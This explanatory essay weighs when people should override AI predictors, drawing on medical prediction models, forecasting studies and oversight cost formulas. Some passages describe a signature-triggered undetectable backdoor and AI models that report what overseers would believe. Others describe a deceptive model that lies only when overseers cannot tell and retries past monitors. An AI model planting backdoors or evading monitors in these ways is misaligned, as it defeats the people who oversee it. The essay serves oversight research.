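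Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted formula. (The scale is the one used for the X-ray model, on which guessing scores 0.5.)

The project also tried a less accurate system that produced rules people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The rule described the data correctly, even though asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous. Hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment reduced their death rate to below that of patients in general. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to admit, it might have sent home people who needed intensive care.

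Testing the model on other patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the error, because those with asthma had also received intensive care. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die without it. A model that predicts 5% is calibrated on the hospital's records and has a Brier score of 0.0475. If doctors raise the prediction to 20%, the score on the same records worsens to 0.070, although 20% is the right figure for deciding whether to send someone home. Researchers who compared overrides with recorded outcomes would therefore classify this life-saving correction as a mistake.

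Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says that a model scores better on the test set for learning such patterns. He considers the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who presumably want to predict deaths under the usual care, but not for choosing treatment.

The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern as well. They knew ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but decided not to use the networks because they couldn't tell what similar errors remained. A network might have learned that pregnant women were at low risk, for instance, if they too had received aggressive treatment. The researchers used logistic regression instead. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

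Their caution was justified. About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on data from 14,199 of the project's patients. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression and reproduced the asthma pattern. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk, perhaps because these patients get earlier or more aggressive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the neural network from the 1990s had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based system had no rules about them.

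Changing the asthma weight by hand was a good belief override because the researchers knew a specific fact about how hospitals treated these patients and in which direction it distorted the prediction, as in the broken-leg case. A Scientist AI might not need the override, because a user could ask how likely a patient would be to die if the hospital sent her home. It could also draw on medical texts that explain why asthma is dangerous, but it would have no such texts for a danger that nobody had yet described.

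### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

The pneumonia researchers found their problem before anyone used the networks on patients, but hundreds of American hospitals were already using the Epic Sepsis Model when independent researchers found that it was much less accurate than its developer had reported. Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, designed the model to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic built it with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

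In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial sepsis model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Epic and the researchers disagreed partly about what counted as a correct prediction. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. They also differed about when sepsis begins. A lenient test could count a warning as a success even if it came after doctors had started treatment, when it was useless. The model used antibiotics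 as an input, so some of its warnings may have reflected what doctors already suspected.

Epic responded in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that a higher alert threshold would reduce false alarms and suit doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold does reduce false alarms, but it can't improve the model's AUC of 0.63, which is calculated across all thresholds.

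The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model was also less accurate in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. An overall average can hide a much worse result than this. Suppose 100 of 10,000 questions concern a kind of patient for whom a predictor is right only half the time. If it gets 98.5% of the others right, its overall accuracy is still 98%. A tester who checked 500 answers at random would see only about five for those patients, too few to reveal the problem.

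### What happened after the test

Epic released a second version in November 2022. Each hospital trains it on its own patients, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version scored 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one 0.65 to 0.84. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time the outside results broadly agreed with the developer's. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version.

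The new version also has limits that its headline score doesn't reflect. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of its alarms were correct. The threshold needed to do this was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital couldn't safely copy another hospital's threshold. On Epic's advice, the researchers also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at the four sites, so the test didn't measure accuracy for many of the patients who were already very ill when they arrived.

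The result also depends on which scores the researchers count. The model gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the new version on 31,951 hospital stays. It scored 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but only 0.62 when they counted every score separately. The higher figure describes how well the model picks out patients over a whole stay, but a nurse deciding whether to disregard the current score needs the lower one.

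*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* finds that the accuracy of Epic's other decision tools was also lower and much more variable in outside studies than in the company's own figures.

### Answers that arrive late or never

Hospitals usually learn within days whether a patient has sepsis, so they can soon check a prediction of it. Predictions of rare disasters are much harder to check. Suppose a predictor puts the daily risk of a blackout at one in a million when the true risk is one in a thousand. After 1,000 days without a blackout, the evidence would weakly favour the predictor's wrong figure over the true one, by a likelihood ratio of 2.7.

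Testers would need about 3,000 days (eight years) without a blackout to show with 95% confidence that the daily risk of one is below one in a thousand. To show that it is below one in a million, they would need about 8,200 years without a blackout, and the grid would have to stay the same throughout. They could save time by watching many grids at once, but only if no single hidden fault affected them all.

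Some predictions can never be checked against an observed answer. Bengio and colleagues (2026) class the intentions, thoughts and beliefs of agents as unobservable, so even an ideal predictor can only infer how probable they are. This includes whether another AI system intends to deceive its developers, and overseers may want a predictor's help with that question more than with any other.

### A backdoor that testing can't find

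All these problems can arise even if everyone acts in good faith. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can build a model that passes every test but still gives the answer he wants on cases he chooses.

One of their methods uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that any program can check. The trainer adds a component to an ordinary model that looks for a valid signature hidden in small details of the input. The model answers normally unless it finds one, in which case it gives the answer the trainer wants. A supplier who had the key could get the predictor to rate a toxic drug safe by making tiny changes to the drug's file.

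Testers who can only submit inputs and read the answers would have to forge a signature to notice anything wrong. If forging one meant guessing 128 secret bits, a billion random tests would have less than one chance in 10^29 of succeeding. The proof assumes that no efficient program can forge signatures, and much of internet security depends on the same assumption.

An inspector who could read the model's code might notice the component that checks signatures. The paper therefore gives another method, in which the trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Even an inspector who has the finished model and its training data has no efficient way to tell it from one trained without tampering. This result needs a stronger assumption, that a certain mathematical problem is hard to solve. It also applies only to some simple training methods, not to the large networks a general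 predictor would use.

The proofs cover only backdoors that someone plants, so they don't show that one could arise by accident. A company that trains its own predictor and generates its own random numbers is at less risk from a supplier. It could also reword each file before the predictor reads it, which would probably destroy a hidden signature. But it can't rule out a backdoor just by testing the predictor's answers, however many it tests.

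### Reporting what people would believe

A predictor might also learn to mislead its examiners without anyone intending it. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe this problem in their 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief could steal the diamond and place a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may represent the theft internally, because it has to work out what will happen in the vault to predict the video, but its trainers see only the video.

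If trainers teach an AI that predicts video from a camera guarding a diamond to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?", it could learn to report what it knows or what a person watching the video would believe. The two policies give different answers only when somebody has fooled the camera, which is when the trainers most need an honest answer.

Testing can even favour a predictor that repeats experts' mistakes over one that tells the truth. Suppose experts grade 10,000 answers and are wrong about 100 of the questions. A predictor that always told the truth would score 99%, and one that always reported what the experts believed would score 100%. The experts can correct for this only if they later learn the truth from another source, such as an autopsy that shows whether a diagnosis was right.

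The Scientist AI addresses the problem with a factual syntax, in which users could ask directly whether the diamond is there. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, claims only a partial solution. He argues that, given enough data and computing power, people could trust the predictor whenever it was highly confident, although it could still answer "unknown" when it has learned the truth. That is useful for a guardrail, which can treat "unknown" as a reason to refuse, but less useful if refusing also causes deaths, as it may in a drug trial.

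When asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meanings of the unobserved variables would drift. For example, "the drug is safe" might come to mean "regulators would consider the drug safe". These statements are almost always both true or both false, so a predictor that confused them would seldom make a visible mistake. Bengio and colleagues expect the wrong meaning to fit the data as a whole less well, because it also has to agree with measurements, translations and logical consequences. They present this as an assumption that developers should test on any real system.

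### What the Scientist AI's safety bound covers

Bengio and colleagues say their safety theorem doesn't require a full solution to this problem. The theorem limits the share of predictors that are dangerous after training to at most *R* × *C*, where *R* is the share that are dangerous before training and *C* is the largest factor by which training can increase that share.

The proof sorts all possible predictors into bands, so that those in the same band have about the same total error. Suppose there are two bands. Before training, one predictor in a billion is dangerous in the first band and three in a billion in the second, so *R* is three in a billion, the larger share. If training can multiply the dangerous share within a band by at most 100, then *C* is 100, and the bound, *C* times *R*, is three in ten million. If training ends in the first band 70% of the time and in the second 30%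 of the time, the chance of ending with a dangerous predictor is at most 1.6 in ten million, which is within the bound.

The argument depends on *R* and *C* being small. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be small because harms like those in the chatbot example require many errors that fit together. There are many ways to spread a given total error over an enormous number of questions, and very few of them would support a particular harmful plan. They base their case for a small *C* on consequence-invariance. They have not established either claim for a specific scenario.

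Developers could test the claim about *R* by searching for dangerous predictors among many with similar total error. Finding several would refute the claim, but finding none would be only weak evidence for it. If one in 10,000 predictors were dangerous, a search of 1,000 would find none about 90% of the time. Bengio and colleagues accept that such searches can refute their claim but can't certify it.

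The wider argument also requires that at least one of the theories the predictor can consider is correct, that the prior is neutral, and that nobody chose the data to steer the result. Training must give enough weight to questions about harm, and the ideal posterior must be safe over a whole series of answers when it operates behind the guardrail.

That last condition matters because the theorem measures danger by the ideal posterior's own estimates, which can be wrong. Suppose a drug harms the liver by a mechanism that does not show up in the data. The posterior might put the risk at 0.1% when the true risk is 30%. A predictor that reported 0.1% would be honest, and the theorem would not class it as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues state that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards, and don't cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by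 too little data or computing power. The theorem therefore does not protect against errors like the one about asthma, where a single wrong pattern could have harmed many patients without any coordination.

Bengio and colleagues' separate argument for accuracy has a similar gap. It assumes that the predictor approaches the posterior on the kinds of questions people typically ask once it is in use. They note that the predictor may still be overconfident on rare questions, just as well-established scientific theories have failed when experiments reached new conditions. Questions about an unprecedented disaster are likely to be among the rare ones.

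The theorem also doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor, users who design queries to confuse it, or groups of predictors that interact. It assumes that developers followed the prescribed training, so it wouldn't apply to a predictor with a planted backdoor. It may not apply to LawZero's first systems either. According to 80,000 Hours' *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), LawZero is training small models from scratch and also adapting existing ones. Adapting models is quicker but loses the mathematical guarantees.

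### Is human judgement any better verified?

People who favour deference can reply that nobody has verified the toxicologist either. The company sees what happens only with the drugs she approves. She may have judged a few dozen similar cases, and some of the outcomes won't be known for years. She could also hide what she believes or take a bribe. A company can test a predictor on 100,000 old cases and word each question ten different ways, which it could never do with her.

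Doctors also recognise some sepsis late. When the new Epic model correctly warned of sepsis, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors first tested for it or treated it, depending on the health system. But at the setting the researchers used, the model missed 40% of cases, so it could not replace the doctors.

The reply works well against anyone who treats human judgement as the standard of truth, but a second opinion can be valuable even if nobody has verified it, as long as it tends to be wrong in different cases. Suppose the doctors at each of 1,000 hospitals have a 10% chance of misjudging a rare condition, independently of the others. About 100 hospitals will get it wrong, and the better results at the other 900 could alert them to the mistake. If all 1,000 hospitals follow one predictor with the same 10% chance of error, the expected number of failing hospitals is still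 100, but there is a 10% chance that all of them fail together, with no better results anywhere to reveal the mistake.

### Tests that narrow the gap

Developers usually test a model on cases chosen at random from the data they trained it on. These cases share the data's flaws, so they couldn't have exposed the asthma error. A better test holds back data from whole hospitals, later years or entire families of drugs. Examiners could also test whether a predictor merely reports what experts believe by asking it about drugs that regulators approved and later withdrew, after training it only on data from before the withdrawals. A predictor that imitates experts would call these drugs safe. One that doesn't imitate them might make the same mistake if the early data held no sign of harm, so the examiners would need drugs for which the early data contained evidence of harm that experts missed.

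Live forecasting goes further, because nobody knows the answers when the predictor gives its estimates. It works best if people don't act on the forecasts. A doctor who responds to a sepsis warning may prevent the sepsis, making the warning look like a false alarm. When the hospitals in the 2026 study adopted the new sepsis model, they kept the old one running without showing staff its scores. A company could test a drug predictor the same way before relying on it. But live tests can cover only questions that resolve reasonably soon.

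Consistency checks don't require known outcomes, so examiners can use them on questions that may never resolve. If a predictor gives a 3% chance that a drug will damage a patient's liver within one year and a 1% chance that it will do so within ten years, at least one answer is wrong, because the ten years include the first. Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing a predictor's answers across paraphrases, translations and logical consequences, and comparing its answers about a fact with its answers about what people say. But a model with a false belief, such as that asthma protects pneumonia patients, could still be consistent and pass all these checks.

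A passed test should reassure an overseer more if it was more likely to expose the fault she fears. The earlier overseer had a 10% suspicion that the answer was reversed, which left her at odds of 9:1 in favor of the answer. Suppose the predictor then passes a test that would have exposed four in five such faults. Her suspicion should fall to about 2%, and the odds should rise to 45:1. The toxicologist's objection, which would have brought the odds to even before the test, now leaves them at 5:1. If she instead fears a backdoor that no test can expose, a passed test should leave her odds at 9:1.

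## When an override is worth its cost

An organisation that can't fully check its predictor still has to decide whether people may override it. Overrides usually cause some ordinary errors, and they might prevent a disaster. On average, the power to override is worth having if

*q* × *h* × *L* > *d* + *m* × *M*

where, over the same period:

- *q* is the chance that the predictor has a hidden, dangerous flaw
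- *h* is the chance that overseers would catch the flaw in time
- *L* is the loss they would then avoid
- *d* is the ordinary accuracy that overrides cost
- *m* is the chance that an override itself causes a disaster
- *M* is the loss from that disaster.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary error counts as a loss of 1 and that *d* is 30, because the imaginary overseers reduced the right answers in 1,000 from 900 to 870. Suppose also that a disaster is as bad as a million ordinary errors, overseers would catch a dangerous flaw one time in ten, and overrides never cause disasters. If *q* is the chance of a hidden dangerous flaw, the power to override prevents more loss than it causes when *q* × 0.1 × 1,000,000 is more than 30. Anyone who puts *q* above 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000, should therefore accept the 30 extra errors.

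Two people could agree on all the evidence about human accuracy and still disagree about when to override the AI, because one puts *q* at one in a million and the other at one in a hundred.

The answer also depends on how much people use the predictor. If it gives a million answers and overseers spoil them at the same rate, *d* rises to 30,000. The break-even *q* is then 0.3, unless the possible loss grows too. An override that people use every day therefore needs a stronger justification than one they keep for emergencies.

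### If overseers would probably miss the flaw

The example assumes that overseers would catch one dangerous flaw in ten. If they would catch fewer, such a flaw would have to be more likely to justify the same 30 errors.

| Chance that overseers catch the flaw (*h*) | Break-even chance of a flaw (*q*) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 30% |
| 0.003% | 100% |

If *h* is below the value in the last row, the override isn't worth its cost even if the predictor certainly has a flaw. A deceptive model could push *h* that low by lying only when overseers have no way to tell. It may also get more than one attempt. If overseers have a one in ten chance of blocking each dangerous answer, but never realise what they have blocked, a model with three attempts will get at least one past them 99.9% of the time.

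Organisations may assume a high *h* without evidence. Google DeepMind claimed in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, that its models could not scheme, or secretly work against their developers. The argument assumed that people oversee AI systems at least as well as they oversee human employees. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that this was "asserted, not demonstrated". AI systems can produce more than people can review, many copies can share one fault, and reviewers tend to check less as their trust grows. If AI systems also help to write the monitoring and logging software, a flawed model could weaken the oversight.

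Passing a test that exposes 80% of dangerous flaws lowers *q* from 0.001 to about 0.0002, which is below the break-even point of 0.0003. Passing can also lower *h*, because flaws the test misses are probably harder for people to see.

*h* should count only the flaws that overseers would miss without the power in question. Suppose a company can already refuse to act on the predictor's answers, and can catch 10% of dangerous flaws that way. If forcing the predictor's beliefs would raise that to 10.1%, *h* for the belief override is only 0.001. If the override adds 30 errors, it is worth using only when *q* is above 3%, a hundred times the original threshold.

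### If the override could cause a disaster

Someone could bribe an overseer to rate a dangerous drug as safe, or an overseer could dismiss a correct warning that a power grid is about to fail. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for effective oversight, therefore includes the risks of human intervention among those that oversight should reduce.

Suppose an override has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster as bad as the one it might prevent. Its expected cost then rises from 30 to 130, and the break-even *q* rises from 0.0003 to 0.0013.

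If both disasters are bad enough, ordinary accuracy hardly matters. With *L* and *M* both at a billion, the 30 errors are negligible, and the power to override is worth having if *q* × *h* is greater than *m*, that is, if overseers are more likely to prevent a disaster than to cause one. If they would catch one flaw in ten, *q* has to be more than ten times *m*. Supporters of an override therefore can't justify it just by pointing out how terrible a disaster would be, because an override could cause an equally terrible one.

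### Five policies compared

Organisations can also limit when and how people override. The comparison below uses the earlier figures for a free override and sets both *L* and *M* to one million. The other numbers are guesses, chosen to show how the policies differ.

- *No override.* People always follow the predictor.
- *Free override.* *d* is 30 and *h* is 0.1, as before, but there is now a 1-in-50,000 chance of causing a disaster.
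- *Override only with stated private information.* Overseers must name a fact that the predictor lacks. They override 40 answers instead of 150, correcting 25 and spoiling 15, so accuracy improves by 10. *h* falls to 0.03, because an overseer who merely suspects a flaw has no new fact to state.
- *Bounded adjustment.* Overseers can move a probability by at most 10 percentage points, the limit in one of the experiments on forecasting students' scores. If the company acts on whatever is more likely than not, they can reverse only answers that the predictor held at 50% to 60%. Suppose there are 40 of these and 22 are right. With their usual skill, overseers correct about 11 and spoil about 2, a gain of 9. But they can hardly ever stop a confident, dangerous answer, so *h* is 0.001.
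- *One-way veto.* Overseers make only the half of their usual overrides that are in the cautious direction, which cost 15. *h* stays at 0.1, and *m* is zero as long as refusing is safe.

The last three columns give the net benefit in ordinary errors avoided, for three values of *q*.

| Policy | *d* | *h* | *m* × *M* | No flaw | *q* = 0.0002 | *q* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
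| Free override | 30 | 0.1 | 20 | −50 | −30 | +50 |
| Stated private information | −10 | 0.03 | 5 | +5 | +11 | +35 |
| Bounded adjustment | −9 | 0.001 | 1 | +8 | +8 | +9 |
| One-way veto | 15 | 0.1 | 0 | −15 | +5 | +85 |

On these figures, bounded adjustment is best if the predictor is certain to be sound, and the veto is best once *q* exceeds about 0.0003. The free override is never best, because the veto catches as many flaws with smaller losses. This assumes that refusal is safe. If a wrong veto had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the veto would be worse than no override in all three columns.

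Bounded adjustment would protect people better if the company required a high probability before acting. For example, if it starts a trial only when a drug is at least 95% likely to be safe, lowering a 98% estimate by ten points is enough to stop the trial.

A company could also let overseers stop anything without giving a reason, but require a new fact before they make any answer less cautious.

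Fildes and Goodwin report in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* that companies adjust their statistical forecasts far too often. They contrast a gut feeling that a forecast looks wrong with a good reason to change it, such as a promotion next month that the forecast doesn't take into account. In an experiment, people made better use of statistical forecasts when they had to record a reason for each change.

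But an override can follow the rules without improving the prediction. US federal probation officers may override a risk score for certain policy reasons, such as when someone is a sex offender or persistently violent (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*). *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, 2020) found that officers' overrides did not improve prediction. A company that asks for private information should therefore check later whether such information predicted anything.

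Overseers also need to know which information the predictor has already used. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, who found that people with private information weigh an algorithm's advice less naively when they can see which features it uses.

### Leaving confident answers to the machine

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) is the most careful attempt to find the best division of work between people and AI, judged by accuracy alone. Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the chest X-ray experiment. In July 2024, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true, after seeing the probability of truth given by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. GPT-4o had no internet access, but participants could look things up, and they earned more for accurate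 answers.

The researchers measured how often people were right at each level of AI confidence, which let them compare people's accuracy with the accuracy of simply following the AI. These are three examples from their estimates.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Right if people follow the AI | Right if people see it and decide |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
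| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when it was uncertain and worse when it was confident. The best policy was therefore to follow the AI automatically when the probability it gave was below 33% or above 69%, and otherwise to show people the probability and let them decide.

An experiment in September 2024 compared this policy with others, using a new group of participants. People were right 68.9% of the time without the AI and 72.3% when they saw its answer and decided every case. Always following the AI would have been right 73.3% of the time. The best policy, which left the uncertain cases to people, reached 74.9%, or 74.7% when the AI's probability was hidden in those cases. So people's judgement improved accuracy in the uncertain cases, but showing them the AI's answer added little.

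People under-used the AI's confident answers mainly because they overrated their own information. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting people to weight the AI's answer properly would add only 0.1 points. The radiologists, however, weren't overconfident about their own reading. Telling overseers how accurate the predictor is may therefore help less than showing them how often they are wrong.

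In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate how accurate decisions would be with GPT-5.6 Sol, a mid-2026 frontier model, using web search. Always following the model would be right 86.4% of the time. The best policy would still let people decide 13.9% of the statements, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. Letting people decide every statement would lower accuracy to 83.0%. That is 34 more errors per 1,000 statements than always following the model, close to the 30 in the invented example.

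These figures assume that people would respond to the new model as they did to GPT-4o in 2024. When the researchers checked 20 of the model's apparent errors, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the answer key. The participants were members of the public, so experts with private information might add more than they did.

The result also assumes that the AI's probabilities are calibrated. Agarwal and colleagues consider this a fairly weak requirement, because a designer who knows the truth about a sample of cases can correct the probabilities. This correction works for statements that someone can look up, but not for questions whose answers nobody knows. If a hidden flaw led a predictor to give a dangerous drug a 98% chance of being safe, the most accurate policy would approve the drug without human review. The rule that keeps *d* low would also bring *h* close to zero for confident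 mistakes. To keep some protection, the company could let people veto automatic decisions and have them review a random sample.

### When a mandatory reviewer makes decisions worse

In theory, adding a person need not reduce accuracy. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) points out that a person who knows which kinds of cases she judges better than the machine can't do worse than either alone, because she could always decide herself or always defer to the machine. In practice, people often misjudge which of the two is better. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. They lost accuracy when making decisions but gained when creating things.

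A reviewer can also make decisions worse, even if she judges the evidence correctly, when her goals differ from the organisation's. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) studies an organisation that sees an algorithm's prediction and then either acts on it or lets a reviewer decide. The reviewer has private information and updates her beliefs correctly, but may weigh the possible outcomes differently from the organisation.

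Suppose a company wants to stop a drug trial if the risk of harm is above 10%, while the reviewer, who dislikes delays, stops it only above 30%. They disagree when the risk is between 10% and 30%. Going ahead is worth 1 to the company if the drug is safe and −9 if it is harmful, and stopping is worth 0. The company would stop the trial at the risks in the table if it had to decide without the reviewer.

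| Risk according to the predictor | Risk after the reviewer's own evidence | What the reviewer does | Average value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% or 25%, equally likely | Goes ahead either way | −0.5 |
| 15% | 5% (three times in four) or 45% | Goes ahead at 5%, stops at 45% | +0.375 |
| 35% | 32% or 38%, equally likely | Stops either way | 0 |
| 35% | 25% or 45%, equally likely | Goes ahead at 25%, stops at 45% | −0.75 |

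Xu proves that letting the reviewer decide is strictly better only if her evidence can lead her to either action and the company, if it saw that evidence, would agree with her each time. Only the second row meets both conditions. The last two rows show that a better-informed reviewer can do more harm. Her weak evidence in the third row never changes the decision, but her stronger evidence in the fourth is enough to make her go ahead when the company would still want to stop.

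Xu shows that after some predictions the organisation should act without the reviewer, unless her goals match the organisation's or her evidence can settle the question. Xu treats Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as a rule that the person always decides. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads it as requiring only that a person be able to override the system, not that one be present. But a reviewer who can override every answer and whose goals differ from the organisation's could still cause the losses in the table.

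This theory gives a reason not to make every decision depend on a reviewer, but it assumes that the organisation can trust the prediction. If the predictor might have a hidden flaw, acting without the reviewer also removes any chance that she would catch it.

### Systems that choose when to ask a person

Computer scientists have developed methods, called *learning to defer*, for automatically dividing cases between people and models. *Predict Responsibly* (2017), an early paper, found that models trained to account for a human decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses could outperform both that person and a model working alone.

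The basic rule is that whoever is more likely to be right should decide the case. If a model is 80% sure of its best answer and an expert is right in 85% of such cases, the model should pass the case to the expert, but it should answer if the expert is right in only 75%.

An expert's accuracy can change within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper presents a system that tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and sends the expert fewer cases when accuracy drops. It was more accurate than standard methods, but the experts in the tests were simulated. The system gets feedback only on cases it passes to the expert, so it learns nothing new about the expert's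 accuracy while it answers every case itself.

Experts also have limited time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model that hands cases to a small group of experts, whose answers arrive late. Sending a case has a greater downside when the experts are busy.

If a person has to make every decision, the system can still limit when it gives advice. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) describes a system that learns which advice a person tends to reject. It gives advice only when the person is likely to accept it and it is likely to be worth the time needed to resolve a disagreement. If the system contradicts people too often, they may start to ignore it altogether.

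All these methods can reduce ordinary errors, but they let the predictor influence which of its answers people examine. Overseers who rely on it for safety therefore need a way to intervene in cases it hasn't referred to them.

### Scoring the overrides

An organisation can replace some of the guesses in the formula with measurements. Each time someone overrides the predictor, the organisation should record the predictor's probability, the person's own probability or decision, and the reason for the override, before anyone knows the outcome. Once the outcome is known, it can subtract the person's Brier score from the predictor's. If the average difference is positive, the overrides improved accuracy.

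Judging whether one person's overrides improve on the AI's predictions takes many overrides. Someone whose overrides are no better than coin tosses will get at least 12 out of 20 right about a quarter of the time, but at least 60 out of 100 right only about 3% of the time. Pooling different people's overrides by reason may give an answer sooner. A company might learn that objections based on new laboratory results usually improve its predictions, while objections based on a drug's resemblance to an older one usually don't. It could then let overseers override more freely for the first reason and treat the second only as evidence.

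Vetoes are harder to score because the company doesn't normally see what a vetoed action would have led to (the selective labels problem). To observe some of these outcomes, the company can let some vetoed low-risk actions go ahead under close supervision.

People will also stop overriding if it damages their careers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that staff not be penalised for overriding where managers measure their output, and that overseers train on cases where the system is known to be wrong. Article 26 of the AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

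An overseer's record on ordinary overrides measures *d* but is weak evidence about *h*. Someone who does poorly on everyday questions may still notice that the predictor has been tampered with. An organisation should therefore use that record to widen or withdraw the power to change routine answers, but use drills to judge the power to stop the system. If it plants 50 dangerous faults and overseers catch five, its best estimate of *h* is 10%, with a plausible range from about 3% to 22%. In the original example, that range puts the break-even *q* between about 0.0001 and 0.0009. The organisation can estimate *m* similarly, by having testers try to persuade overseers to release dangerous answers.

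Drills can include only faults that somebody has thought of. If a model deliberately hides its faults, the organisation should assume that *h* is lower than the value estimated from drills.
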